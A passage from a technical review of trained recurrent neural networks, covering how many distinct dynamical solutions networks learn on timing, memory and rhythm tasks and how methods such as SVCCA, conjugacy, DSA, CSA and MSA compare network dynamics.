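| +1 | +√2 | (0.59, 0.41) | (0, 1) | (−0.83, 1.83) | (−2, 3) |
| +1 | −√2 | (3.41, −2.41) | (0, 1) | (4.83, −3.83) | (−2, 3) |
| −1 | +√2 | (−3.41, 2.41) | (0, 1) | (−4.83, 3.83) | (−2, 3) |
| −1 | −√2 | (−0.59, −0.41) | (0, 1) | (0.83, −1.83) | (−2, 3) |

All four networks have zero error at step 2. The two rotation networks have returned to (1, 0) by step 8. The other two differ at step 3 but agree again at every even step, and their values grow without limit, reaching (−14, 15) at step 8.

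For W = [[a, b], [c, d]], the task requires that a² + bc = 0 and c(a + d) = 1. The second condition rules out a + d = 0, so no continuous path of exact solutions connects a matrix with a positive a + d to one with a negative a + d. The 45-degree rotation (a + d = 1.41) and its negative (a + d = −1.41) therefore lie on separate pieces of the solution set, much like the islands in the nonlinear network.

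Within one piece, we can move continuously from one kind of dynamics to another while the error stays at zero. The matrix [[p, −p²], [1, 1 − p]] solves the task exactly for every value of p. With p = 0, the state reaches the target and stays there. With p = 0.5, it spirals in to zero and is close to it by step 8. With p = 1, it returns to its starting point every six steps, and with p = 2 it spirals outward. The first three resemble the three solutions of the nonlinear network, although a closed loop in a linear network does not attract nearby states, so it is not a limit cycle.

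The task puts only two conditions on four weights, so it has a family of solutions. The family splits into separate branches because the network has to apply the same weights twice, and a matrix can have several square roots. If the network could learn the whole jump from (1, 0) to (0, 1) as one matrix, the solutions would form a single continuous plane. Turner and colleagues ran gradient descent on both the one-step and two-step versions and obtained the patterns that the algebra predicts.

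### Timing and memory in larger networks

A harder task might allow more solutions because there are more ways to do it, or fewer because it constrains the network more. Turner and colleagues trained 400 vanilla RNNs, with 20 to 50 units, on each of three tasks: delayed discrimination, interval reproduction and interval discrimination. In interval discrimination, the network receives two identical pulses and must report whether the wait before the first pulse was longer or shorter than the wait between the two. Each wait lasts 10 to 30 steps. For all three tasks, the target mean squared error on the training trials was 10⁻⁴.

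Interval reproduction requires the network to measure time twice, from "Ready" to "Set" and from "Set" to its own output pulse. One example network uses a single path through activity space for both measurements. "Ready" starts the state along a path that leads to the output pulse, and "Set" moves the state back to an earlier point on that path. Traveling from that point to the output pulse must take as long as the interval just measured. Another network uses separate regions for the two measurements. After "Ready", its state follows an almost circular route, and "Set" moves it to a different region to time the response.

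The interval discrimination networks show a similar contrast between shared and separate paths. In delayed discrimination, some networks store the first pulse's height at slow points and others store it on limit cycles. An experimenter could record this difference in activity during the trial.

### Reducing a network to a graph

Turner and colleagues developed a procedure that turns each network into a small directed graph, which they call its reduced dynamics. They did this because comparing 400 networks by eye would be impractical, and the usual search for fixed points would miss much of what a timing network does.

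They start with the path the hidden state follows without input. At the points where the task could deliver a pulse, they deliver one and let the network run until its state enters a cycle or nearly stops moving. Each run adds a branch to the graph and can last much longer than a training trial.

Many branches soon follow the same route, so the next step is to merge them. For a state h on one branch and a state g on another, Turner and colleagues compute the score

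2‖h − g‖ / (v(h) + v(g)),

where v is the distance that the state moves in one step. The score measures the gap between two trajectories in units of their own speed. Two states that are 0.01 apart and move 0.1 per step have a score of 0.1, so a tenth of a step separates them. If a run of successive pairs stays below a threshold, the branches merge at the start of that run.

The graph is still large, with one node for each state. Local rules then compress structures of up to four nodes wherever this loses no information needed for the comparison. In the final graph, each node stands for a region of activity space in which the output is the same and the same inputs lead in and out. Arrows show where the state goes by itself or after a particular pulse. A limit cycle becomes a node with an arrow back to itself. In the network that uses one path for both intervals, the "Set" pulse leads from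 a node back to itself.

The graph of an interval reproduction network shows which type of solution the network has, but not how it matches the two intervals, because compression discards durations. In interval reproduction, four graphs accounted for 93 per cent of the 400 networks. In interval discrimination, the four most common graphs accounted for 88 per cent. In delayed discrimination, the eight most common accounted for only 69 per cent, leaving 124 networks with rarer graphs.

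Turner and colleagues describe each task as having a handful of solution types, which fits the timing tasks better than delayed discrimination. They note that the procedure compressed the delayed discrimination graphs less because that task has more kinds of input. The procedure may therefore account for some of the extra variety. Lowering the adjustable merging threshold also preserves finer distinctions, so the exact number of types is not very informative.

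### What happens outside the training range

Networks with different types of solution can behave differently when tested outside the training distribution. In interval reproduction, Turner and colleagues delayed the "Set" pulse beyond the 50 steps used in training. When the delay was long enough, the network with a single path produced its output pulse before "Set" arrived, because its state had reached the end of the path. The network with the circular route had a limit cycle. Its state returns to the same point after each full turn, so the network cannot distinguish an interval from one that is a full turn longer. In some networks, a "Set" pulse that came after the output pulse triggered a second output, although activity on the training trials had given no sign of this. The link between trajectories and behaviour was less clear for interval discrimination.

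These tests may create some of the differences they find. Training imposes no requirements outside its own range, so networks can be expected to vary there in ways that may have little to do with how they perform the task. For example, two of the four common types in interval reproduction behave similarly throughout the training intervals and differ only after the output pulse, so someone interested in how networks reproduce an interval could reasonably count them as one. The differences between shared and separate paths, and between slow points and limit cycles, are present during ordinary trials, so this concern does not apply to them.

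Turner and colleagues also tried to predict a network's type from its activity on the training trials. They measured features such as the curvature of a trajectory, its final speed and the angle between the trajectories of two periods. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was trained on these features in 90 per cent of the networks and tested on the remaining 10 per cent. Over 50 repetitions, it did better than chance on every task. In interval reproduction, it confused the two types that differ only after the output pulse. In interval discrimination, it could separate networks with limit cycles from those without. Activity on the training trials therefore contains some information about a network's long-run dynamics, but not enough to identify its type reliably.

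The architecture affected how often each type of solution appeared. Turner and colleagues trained 400 GRUs and 400 LSTMs on interval reproduction. The most common type among the GRUs appeared in none of the 400 vanilla networks, but some other types appeared in all three architectures. A modeller who trained one GRU and one vanilla network could find the same solution or two different ones, depending on chance.

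### When memory rests on slow points and when on a cycle

These results show that several types of solution exist but do not explain why a given network learns one rather than another. In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025) trained about 80,000 networks to find out which conditions favour slow points and which favour limit cycles. In their simplest task, the network must output zero during a delay and then one during a short response period. In a fuller version, one of two cues appears before the delay, and the network must respond on the matching output channel.

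They began with networks of 100 units, restricting the recurrent weights so that two variables govern the activity of the whole network and its flow can be plotted in two dimensions. The three networks they show all had a delay of 75 milliseconds and differed only in learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. At a learning rate of 1, the network failed to learn. At 0.01, it learned a limit cycle, and at 0.0001 it learned a region of slow points, which the network's state takes the full delay to cross.

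During the trial, the units in both successful networks became active one after another. After the trial, the network with the limit cycle replayed this sequence, while the other settled into constant activity. The mechanism could also change during training. One network first formed a line of slow points, which then bent and closed into a limit cycle, so its mechanism depended on when training stopped.

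Two simplified models help explain the effect of the learning rate. The slow-point model has one variable that follows dx/dt = x² + r, with r small and positive. The variable slows down near zero and takes about π/√r to pass it, so a delay of length T requires r to be near π²/T². In the limit-cycle model, the variable is sin(2πrt), and the output switches on when it turns negative, after half a period, so r must be 1/(2T). In both models, if a training step makes r too small, the response comes only after the trial has ended. Small changes in r then no longer affect the error, so the gradient is zero and learning stops.

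A rough calculation, assuming the response lasts about as long as the delay, shows how this danger grows with the delay. For slow points, the margin for error in r shrinks as T⁻² while the gradient grows as T², so the largest safe learning rate falls as T⁻⁴. For a limit cycle, the margin shrinks as T⁻¹ and the gradient grows as T, so the largest safe learning rate falls as T⁻². In their full analysis, Kurtkaya and colleagues put the exponent between −4 and −5 for slow points and between −2 and −3 for limit cycles, depending on the relative lengths of the delay and the response.

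They then trained networks with unrestricted weights on the cue task. The measured exponents were 4.05 for slow points and 2.72 for limit cycles, both within the predicted ranges. Doubling the delay therefore divides the highest learning rate that still produces slow points by about 17, and the highest that still produces limit cycles by about 7. With short delays and low learning rates, the networks could learn either mechanism. As the delay or the learning rate increased, they learned only limit cycles, and with further increases they did not learn at all.

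A small change to the task had an even larger effect. When the output also had to return to zero for 50 milliseconds after the response, the unrestricted networks developed only oscillating solutions and no slow-point ones. In a comparison of 1,600 networks, a requirement of 30 milliseconds was enough to shift most of the two-variable networks to limit cycles. This is probably because a circling state leaves the response region on its own, whereas the slow-point network shown earlier came to rest after its response. Two laboratories could describe their task in the same words but differ in this detail, and so report different mechanisms.

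The counts depend on an automatic classifier that used the frequency content of each successful network's activity to label it as either slow-point or limit-cycle. Kurtkaya and colleagues accept that high-dimensional networks may store a memory in other ways, which a classifier with only two labels for success would not reveal. Their results still complicate Turner and colleagues' view that the space of solutions is primarily a property of the task. The task may determine which solutions exist, but in these experiments the learning rate strongly affected which one training reached.

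### Different ways to change rhythm

The networks in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* must all oscillate, but they do so in different ways. Each has 100 units, and its output is the unweighted average of their activities. A brief pulse sets which of four frequency bands the network must produce: theta (4–7 Hz), alpha (8–13 Hz), beta (14–29 Hz) or gamma (30–50 Hz). The network must then keep up that rhythm for several seconds without input. Training rewards it for concentrating the power of its output in the correct band, and adjusts both the weights and each unit's time constant, which sets how quickly the unit responds.

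The 20 networks, trained from different random seeds, differed most clearly in how they switched from alpha to beta. In seven, the units largely stopped oscillating in the alpha band. In the other 13, the units kept oscillating in that band, but their timing shifted so that their contributions cancelled in the average. In one of these 13, the average unit's alpha oscillation nearly doubled in strength after the switch to beta, yet alpha was almost absent from the output. An observer who saw only the output could not tell this network from one whose units had stopped producing alpha.

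The beta and gamma rhythms often relied on overlapping sets of units. In one network with a large overlap, a shift in the units' average activity moved the state from near one unstable fixed point to near another. The linear approximation predicted an oscillation of 27.7 Hz at the first and 34.4 Hz at the second, each within the required band. Across the 20 networks, the correlation between the units' beta and gamma amplitudes ranged from 0.46 to 0.92, so some networks shared units between the two rhythms far more than others.

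Other features were consistent across networks. Theta involved many units, and its pattern of participation mostly differed from those of the other rhythms. Beta and gamma depended on the fastest units. Holding the fastest tenth of units at their average activity nearly eliminated both rhythms in the typical network, while doing the same to the slowest tenth left most of the gamma power intact. Fast rhythms therefore relied on the same kind of units across networks, although the networks removed alpha from the output in different ways. Some of this freedom comes from the training objective, which depends only on the distribution of power in an average, so a network can meet it whether its units produce no alpha or produce alpha that cancels out.

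### Why the 2019 survey found more agreement

Turner and colleagues describe their results as superficially opposite to those of Maheswaranathan and colleagues, and attribute the difference to the choice of tasks and to their own use of unexpected inputs. The choice of tasks probably matters more, because Maheswaranathan and colleagues also looked beyond what happens during a trial. Their 2019 graphs for the flip-flop task showed where the network's state goes when left alone after a small displacement.

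Turner and colleagues trained vanilla networks on context-dependent integration using the 2019 survey's protocol. Every network formed an approximate line attractor. The researchers then tested the networks with five input patterns that add up to zero, so any output left at the end was an error. The errors varied considerably, even among networks with very low training error. Longer training reduced this variation but did not eliminate it. The networks also differed in properties such as their second-largest eigenvalue and the alignment of their input weights with the line attractor. Turner and colleagues regard these differences as quantitative variation within one kind of solution, and so agree with the survey about this task.

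That agreement is limited because, in all five tests, input arrived only on the channel that the context cued the network to integrate. The tests therefore measured how accurately the networks integrate but, like the 2019 eigenvalue analysis, did not examine how they ignore the other channel.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that whether a task admits several types of solution depends mainly on how often the output has to be informative. In the three tasks of the 2019 survey, the output must carry a stored sign, a wave or a running total throughout the trial. In the tasks that produced several types, the output has to be informative only at the end. During the gap in delayed discrimination, the output is zero whatever the height of the first pulse, so the memory can take any form that the network can read out later. The two-neuron network has even more freedom because its output counts at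 only a single moment.

No direct test of this conjecture seems to have been published, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Jarne and Laje (2019), in *Graceful degradation of recurrent neural networks as a function of network size*, trained networks of 50 units on several short tasks and penalised output errors at every time step. One of their flip-flop networks held its low output on a limit cycle, as did some networks in the related flip-flop task described earlier. On a task that required a high output only after two simultaneous pulses, one network used fixed points for all four input combinations, while another used limit cycles for the two combinations with a single pulse. The networks differed even though the output in these tasks was informative for most of the trial.

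A network's state can circle while its output stays constant, because the state can move in directions that the readout ignores. When the output had to oscillate, every network that Jarne and Laje trained used a limit cycle. An output that must change in a prescribed way may therefore restrict the dynamics more than one that only has to hold a value, however informative that value is.

The post-response requirement studied by Kurtkaya and colleagues fits the conjecture that requiring more of the output leaves fewer solutions, but they added a period of silence, which carries no information about the cue. The rhythm-switching networks had to produce the right output for about 89 per cent of each interval and still learned different mechanisms, although their training objective left the exact waveform free. The conjecture could be tested directly by training networks on two versions of delayed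 discrimination, one with a silent gap and one in which the output must indicate the height of the first pulse throughout the gap. If the conjecture is right, the second version should produce fewer types of solution.

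## What counts as the same dynamics, and how it is measured

In their 2019 survey, Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the same trained networks by representational geometry and by graphs of fixed points, and the two methods led to different conclusions. Every method of comparison counts some differences between networks and ignores others, so part of the dispute over universality is about which differences should count.

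### Aligning recorded activity

The most common methods compare recorded activity. Researchers give two networks the same inputs, record both hidden states at every step, and look for a linear transformation that makes the two records match. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used two such methods, singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA).

SVCCA first reduces each network's activity to its directions of greatest variance, usually keeping enough of them to cover about 95 per cent of the total. It then finds a weighted sum of those directions in each network such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then a further pair of sums, and so on. The similarity score is the average of these correlations. CKA keeps every direction but gives more weight to those with more variance. In the survey, both methods led to the same conclusions about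 which networks group together.

SVCCA and CKA compare the states that two networks visit without using their order in time, so they don't capture the rule that leads from one state to the next. Shuffling the time steps of both recordings in the same way leaves every correlation unchanged, even though the shuffled sequence no longer follows any sensible update rule. Both methods also give little weight to directions with little variance, but in some of Qian and Pehlevan's memory networks, those directions had the greatest causal influence on the output.

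Maheswaranathan and colleagues showed that these scores can be misleading. They gave trained and untrained vanilla RNNs the inputs of the context-dependent integration task and compared their activity with SVCCA. In one example, a trained tanh network matched two untrained networks, one with tanh and one with ReLU, better than it matched a trained ReLU network. Across many networks, trained and untrained ReLU networks were on average more similar to each other than to tanh networks.

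A likely reason is that an untrained network also responds to its inputs. Its state depends on what it has recently received, and the activation function shapes that response even before training. The SVCCA score doesn't depend on the readout or the error, so it gives no special weight to the directions that training has made useful. For the same reason, a high SVCCA score between a trained network and a neural recording is weak evidence of a shared solution unless untrained networks score clearly lower.

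### What a graph of fixed points leaves out

The fixed-point graphs in the 2019 survey show where the state goes after a small displacement, but not how long it takes to get there. Two networks can have the same graph even if memories recover from a disturbance in two steps in one network and fifty in the other.

The method is also fragile because it requires graphs of the same size. A slight change in the weights can create a stable point and a saddle side by side, in a region where they barely affect any trajectory. The network behaves almost as before, but its table of transitions has two extra rows, so the comparison is no longer possible.

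*Topological Characteristics for the Analysis of Vector Fields*, a 2026 paper on comparing dynamical systems, describes the Conley index, which could help. The index assigns algebraic invariants to isolated sets of states that the dynamics never leave, such as a fixed point or a cycle. Small continuous changes to the dynamics do not alter these invariants, so a stable point and a saddle that have just appeared together cancel out when treated as one set. But methods of this type focus on particular structures and would still omit the speed of the dynamics.

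### The same flow in different coordinates

Dynamical systems theory has a precise definition of sameness, called topological conjugacy. Two systems with update rules f and g are conjugate if there is a continuous, reversible relabelling h of the states such that

h(f(x)) = g(h(x))

for every state x. Updating the first system and then relabelling gives the same result as relabelling and then updating the second. Conjugate systems therefore share a fixed-point topology, and their cycles match as well.

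Topological conjugacy ignores how fast a memory decays. For example, one single-unit memory might keep 90 per cent of its value at each step and another 50 per cent. After ten steps, the first holds 35 per cent of its input and the second 0.1 per cent. The two are still topologically conjugate, because the relabelling h(x) = x^6.58 turns the first into the second for positive states (0.9^6.58 ≈ 0.5). For negative states, the same formula applies to the magnitude and the sign is kept. Smooth conjugacy also requires h to be a diffeomorphism, meaning that both h and its inverse are smooth. Eigenvalues at matching fixed points must then agree, so smooth conjugacy counts the two memories as different, which makes it the more useful standard for a memory task.

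Conjugacy is too strict for trained networks in other respects. It preserves the number of steps in a cycle, so an oscillator that takes 20 steps per turn is not conjugate to one that takes 21. A network with 64 units also cannot be conjugate to one with 256 over their whole state spaces, because no continuous, reversible map exists between spaces of different dimension. Two such networks can be conjugate only on smaller sets of states, such as the surfaces on which their trajectories settle.

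Researchers therefore need a measure of how close two systems come to matching. In *DFORM*, Chen, Vedovati and colleagues (2024) train a model to find a smooth change of coordinates that maps the trajectories of one network onto those of the other, as nearly one-to-one as possible. The remaining mismatch measures how much the networks differ. They found that models trained on a standard neuroscience task could have functionally similar dynamics despite obvious differences in their attractors. A later paper on the method, *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (2025), develops the mismatch into a continuous index for systems with different topologies, so the systems don't need equal numbers of fixed points.

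DFORM is based on orbital equivalence, which requires paths to match but lets the speed along them differ. Two sine-wave generators with different frequencies can therefore count as equivalent. If the task is to produce a particular frequency, this criterion leaves out what the network had to learn.

### Dynamical Similarity Analysis

*Beyond Geometry* (Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, 2023) introduced another method, Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), which needs only recorded activity. DSA first approximates each network by a linear system and then compares the two systems. This makes the comparison easier because the relabelling between two linear systems can be a matrix, while a nonlinear relabelling is hard to find.

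The first stage relies on Koopman theory, in which a nonlinear system becomes linear if we track enough measurements of its state. Suppose x becomes 0.9x at each step and y becomes 0.5y + x². The rule for y is nonlinear, but x² becomes 0.81x², so the three measurements x, y and x² follow an exactly linear rule. For most systems, an exact linear description would require infinitely many measurements, so researchers use a finite approximation.

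DSA builds its measurements from the past. It joins the state at each step to the states at several earlier steps in one long vector, a procedure called delay embedding. It then reduces these vectors to a fixed number of directions, called the rank, and fits the matrix that best predicts each vector from the one before. If the two networks yield matrices A_x and A_y, the distance between them is

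d = min over orthogonal C of ‖A_x − C A_y C⁻¹‖_F.

The bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the summed squares of all entries. An orthogonal matrix C is a rotation, a reflection or a combination of the two. C appears on both sides of A_y because it must transform both the states and the directions in which they move. Another version of the distance measures an angle between the matrices, ranging from 0 to π.

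Ostrow and colleagues tested both stages on a GRU and a vanilla RNN trained to generate sine waves. The two networks scored as highly similar under the full procedure, but looked different when either the delays or the fitted matrix was left out.

They then applied DSA to 240 networks of 50 units trained on the three-channel flip-flop task, with the four architectures of the 2019 survey and both activation functions. Procrustes analysis, a geometric method that rotates one set of states onto another, grouped the networks by architecture and activation function. Nearly all the DSA distances were close to zero, and a classifier given those distances identified the architecture and activation function with near-chance accuracy.

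This result agrees with the 2019 survey but adds less independent support than it seems to. Ostrow and colleagues relied on the survey for the claim that the networks were equivalent and judged DSA correct because it agreed, so their experiment cannot also confirm the survey. The networks also received identical input sequences, which may explain some of the similarity.

The opposite test is more convincing because Ostrow and colleagues knew which strategy each system used. They simulated three noisy systems with different strategies for a perceptual decision: one with two stable points, one with a line attractor and one with a single stable point. They adjusted the inputs until the average trajectories were indistinguishable. A classifier based on DSA distances identified the strategy almost perfectly across 100 networks of each kind, whereas Procrustes analysis of the average trajectories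 could not readily separate the strategies.

The noise was essential here because it showed how each system responds when pushed off its average path. Procrustes analysis used only the averages, so the test does not show that geometric comparisons must fail. According to *Disentangling Recurrent Neural Dynamics with Stochastic Representational Geometry*, shape comparisons can also distinguish noisy recurrent dynamics when they include the fluctuations around the average.

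Two further tests used a ring attractor, a closed ring of stable states of the kind thought to track head direction. In the first, Ostrow and colleagues passed its activity through increasingly steep sigmoid functions, which bent the ring out of its plane without breaking it. The DSA distance to the least bent version stayed between 0.05 and 0.12 on a scale from 0 to π, while the Procrustes distance grew. In the second, they removed neurons to cut the ring open into a line. As the cut shrank, the DSA distance to the fully opened line stayed near zero until the ring was almost closed, then jumped to nearly π/2.

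### Two networks that differ by a shear

These tests suggest that DSA detects topology and ignores geometry. The formula, however, allows only rotations and reflections, and a small example shows the consequences. Take two linear networks of two units with recurrent matrices

D = [[0.9, 0], [0, 0.5]] and N = [[0.9, 1], [0, 0.5]],

written row by row. Both have eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5. They are also conjugate, since N = P D P⁻¹ with P = [[1, −2.5], [0, 1]], a shear that slides states sideways in proportion to the second unit's activity. But the Frobenius norms of D and N are 1.03 and 1.44, and no rotation or reflection changes them, so the distance must be at least 0.41. The exact minimum is 0.85.

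We can judge the size of that number by comparing D with two networks that differ from it in more consequential ways:

| Network compared with D | Fixed point at zero | Topologically conjugate to D? | Smoothly conjugate to D? | Distance between eigenvalues | Distance d between matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, the sheared copy | stable | yes | yes | 0 | 0.85 |
| [[0.5, 0], [0, 0.1]], which forgets faster | stable | yes | no | 0.57 | 0.57 |
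| [[1.01, 0], [0, 0.5]], which is unstable | saddle | no | no | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The distance d ranks the networks in the opposite order to the one conjugacy would suggest. The network closest to D is the only one with a different topology, and the furthest differs from D only in its coordinates. No threshold on d would therefore separate conjugate from non-conjugate systems.

Whether the shear matters depends on what else is fixed. Suppose a pulse of size 1 arrives on the second unit. In D, the pulse halves at every step and never reaches the first unit. In N, the first unit's activity goes 1, 1.4, 1.51, 1.48 and is still 0.87 after ten steps. This temporary growth in a stable network is called transient amplification. It can carry a memory, as in the chain-like solutions that Qian and Pehlevan describe, and in such a network the shear is part of the mechanism.

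If the input and readout weights can change too, they can cancel the shear completely. With input weights (1, 1) and readout weights (1, 1), D responds to a pulse with the outputs 2, 1.4, 1.06 and so on. With input weights (−1.5, 1) and readout weights (1, 3.5), N produces the same outputs at every step. Observing only these inputs and outputs would give no reason to treat the two as different solutions. Adding noise makes them distinguishable again. If each unit receives independent noise of equal strength, the variance of N's output is more than seven times that of D's.

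The full DSA procedure can give a smaller distance than a direct comparison of the matrices, because it whitens the data, rescaling them so that every retained direction has the same variance. If N's recorded trajectories are exact sheared copies of D's and we keep every direction, whitening removes the shear and the distance is zero. If independent noise of equal strength drives the units of both networks, whitening removes only part of the shear, and without delays the distance is 0.25. The same pair of networks can give 0.85, 0.25 or 0, depending on how the experimenter drives them and processes the recordings.

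Letting C be any invertible matrix would fix this by reducing the distance between D and N to zero, but it would also create a new error. An invertible C can bring [[0.9, 1], [0, 0.9]] as close as we like to [[0.9, 0], [0, 0.9]], although the first network amplifies some pulses almost fourfold and the second amplifies none. Ostrow and colleagues mention this option for anyone who wants only to identify conjugacy. They kept to orthogonal matrices because the distance is then symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, properties that matter for clustering.

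### Relabellings that are not rotations

Whitening can undo a linear change of coordinates but not a nonlinear one. *Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) examines this more general problem and concludes that orthogonal alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient for conjugacy.

Two systems can be conjugate, meaning that they differ only by a relabelling of states, and still have a nonzero DSA distance. A relabelling usually stretches some regions and compresses others, and the matrix that describes its effect on measurements is orthogonal only when the relabelling preserves the relevant measure, which in the simplest case means preserving volume. Godara and colleagues tested this with a rule that moves a number between 0 and 1 a fixed fraction of the way toward 1/2. They made conjugate copies of the rule with wavy relabellings, so a distance that measured conjugacy should be zero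 for every copy. The DSA distance, divided by the square root of the rank, was zero for an unaltered copy and rose to between 0.5 and 0.8 as the relabelling became more uneven.

Orthogonal alignment is also not sufficient for conjugacy. A true relabelling must preserve products, so if it sends the measurement x to y, it must send x² to y². An arbitrary rotation of measurements need not do this. Godara and colleagues give an extreme example using the shift, which moves an endless sequence of symbols by one place. The shift on two symbols leaves two sequences unchanged and the shift on three symbols leaves three, so the two systems cannot be conjugate. Their exact Koopman operators still match under the infinite-dimensional counterpart of a rotation. These systems are much more irregular than a trained flip-flop network, so this failure may be rarer in practice than the other.

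Their alternative, conjugacy-based similarity analysis (CSA), computes a matrix P for each relabelling in a candidate family. P describes how the relabelling changes the measurements, and CSA checks how closely it maps one fitted operator, F, onto the other, G. The distance is the smallest value of ‖P F − G P‖_F / ‖P‖_F over the family. On the contracting rule, this distance never exceeded about 0.08. In another test, Godara and colleagues described the same set of systems with two different families of measurements, which should not have changed the distances between systems. The two sets of distances correlated at 0.977 under CSA, but at only 0.671 under DSA.

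CSA had a considerable advantage in these tests because its family of candidates always contained the true relabelling, which nobody knows in advance for two trained RNNs. The test systems also had only one variable. For higher dimensions, Godara and colleagues suggest using invertible neural networks to generate candidates. For now, their work is stronger as a criticism of DSA than as a replacement for it. The 2023 flip-flop result largely stands, since it consists of small distances across many ordinary networks. But their work weakens any argument that a large DSA distance proves two networks use different dynamics.

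### Inputs, settings and unvisited states

DSA fits a matrix that predicts each state from earlier ones, as though nothing else affected the network. Most tasks supply inputs throughout the trial, so the fitted matrix can mix the effects of the recurrent connections with those of the input. Two networks with the same recurrent dynamics may then look different because they received different inputs.

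*InputDSA* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) fits a recurrent matrix A and an input matrix B together, using the rule xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ, where x is the state and u is the input. It compares the sequences B, AB, A²B and so on, which describe how an input pulse spreads through each network over time. It can also score A and B separately. Like DSA, it aligns networks only by rotations and reflections. That restriction has a justification here, because a shear changes how strongly a given input can move the state.

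One test of InputDSA used four systems, built by combining two recurrent matrices with two input matrices. Each system had 20 dimensions, only two of which were observed. The test measured how cleanly the distances separated systems with different recurrent matrices, on a scale where 1 is best. In one example, DSA scored 0.6 and InputDSA 0.94. InputDSA also separated the input matrices, with a score of 0.83. In context-dependent integration, a network can ignore a stream by changing either its input or its recurrent dynamics, so a comparison needs separate scores for the two. When InputDSA was applied to RNNs trained by reinforcement learning, the high performers were dynamically similar and the low performers more varied, which bears directly on universality.

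No method based on recordings can describe states that the network never visited. If a recording of the one-unit memory starts near the positive memory and every pulse is too weak to flip the unit, the data will show only one stable point. The fitted matrix will not include the other memory or the threshold between them. Similarly, some of Turner and colleagues' interval networks differed only after the output pulse, so recordings that ended there would not show the difference. A search for fixed points has an advantage here if it extends beyond the usual trajectories, because the researcher can choose its starting states.

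The number of delays and the rank also affect DSA. Ostrow and colleagues used 75 delays and rank 100 for the flip-flop networks, 100 delays and rank 50 for the decision systems, and 10 delays and rank 1,000 for the bent ring. They recommend choosing these settings by how well the fitted matrix predicts the data, but acknowledge that good ones can be hard to identify. Computing time also limits DSA. One comparison took at least 30 seconds on a graphics processor. At that rate, comparing all pairs of the 2,880 networks that the 2019 survey trained for one task would take about four years. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (2025) is an attempt to reduce this time.

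### Recurrent networks against state-space models

The 2019 warning about untrained networks also applies to DSA. In *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026) trained RNNs and state-space models to remember two angles through a variable delay and then reproduce them in order. Their state-space models had two linear recurrent layers joined by a nonlinearity. Untrained RNNs were the models most similar to the trained state-space models when measured by DSA. Under representational similarity analysis, a purely geometric method, trained RNNs were no closer to trained state-space models than to untrained ones.

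Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino propose metric similarity analysis (MSA), which compares how two networks stretch the same set of inputs. For each input, described here by the two angles and the time, they calculate how far the hidden state moves when one of these numbers changes slightly. If J is the table of these derivatives, the matrix JᵀJ gives lengths and angles as measured within the surface of hidden states. At each point, they then find the directions in which squared length in one network is largest and smallest relative to the other. With λ₁ and λₘ as those two ratios, the local distance is

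1 − √(λₘ/λ₁).

At each input, the distance between two networks is zero if one network stretches every direction by the same factor relative to the other, and it approaches 1 as the stretching becomes more uneven. MSA averages this distance over all the inputs.

MSA therefore detects differences between networks that conjugacy does not distinguish. For example, if an input sets the two units of D and N directly, the local distance between the networks one step later is 0.83, even though a shear maps one onto the other. On the memory task, MSA similarities depended on both the architecture and whether the models had been trained. MSA also showed that the RNN's geometry stayed much the same throughout the delay, while the state-space model's did not. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino suggest this may be because linear recurrence cannot create the ring-shaped attractors that an RNN can use to store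 an angle.

MSA needs the network's own function and a well-described set of inputs, so it suits artificial networks better than sparse neural recordings. It is also unclear how similar a trained RNN and a trained state-space model should be. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino judged the measures by whether they recovered the architecture and training stage. But if two models perform the same task by different mechanisms, the dynamics of one might be closer to those of an untrained network than to those of the other. For instance, an untrained RNN with weak recurrent connections can behave almost linearly, as each layer of a state-space model does. DSA might be detecting a real similarity of this kind, but that similarity would not explain how either model remembers the angles.

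## Similar low-dimensional activity produced by different mechanisms

Every architecture in the 2019 survey learned an approximate line attractor for context-dependent integration, but two networks with the same attractor can ignore the uncued stream in different ways. Plots of their activity may still look alike, so similar plots from a brain circuit and a trained network are weak evidence that the two work in the same way.

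### How a line attractor selects its inputs

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, studied monkeys judging either the motion or the colour of a visual stimulus. They plotted the activity of frontal neurons along a few axes, including one for the monkey's choice and one for each feature. The irrelevant feature still produced clear responses, so the brain did not seem to filter it out before it reached frontal cortex. An RNN trained on the task produced similar trajectories along these axes, and its dynamics suggested how irrelevant evidence could reach frontal cortex without influencing the choice.

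The explanation uses the sum over modes from the linear approximation, Σ λⁿ(ℓ·i)r. On a line attractor, one mode has an eigenvalue λ of 1 and the others die away, so a pulse that displaces the state by i leaves a lasting displacement of

(s·i) ρ,

where ρ is the direction of the line and s is the left eigenvector of the surviving mode, scaled so that s·ρ = 1. The vector s is the selection vector, and i is the effective input, meaning the change in the state immediately after the pulse.

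The selection vector s can point in a different direction from the line of fixed points, so an input pulse perpendicular to the line can still move the state along it once the other modes have decayed. A pulse perpendicular to s has no lasting effect, however far it pushes the state at first. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) describes a trained model with a separate line of fixed points for each context. In each context, the selection vector is approximately perpendicular to the irrelevant input.

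### Changing the input or changing the selection vector

Consider one of the two streams, and let R and I stand for the contexts in which it is relevant and irrelevant. To solve the task, a network needs s_R·i_R to be larger than s_I·i_I. Write s̄ for the average of the two selection vectors and Δs for their difference, so that s_R = s̄ + Δs/2 and s_I = s̄ − Δs/2, and do the same for the inputs. Multiplying out gives

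s_R·i_R = s̄·ī + ½ s̄·Δi + ½ Δs·ī + ¼ Δs·Δi

s_I·i_I = s̄·ī − ½ s̄·Δi − ½ Δs·ī + ¼ Δs·Δi.

When we subtract the second line from the first, the outer terms cancel and leave

Δ(s·i) = s̄·Δi + Δs·ī.

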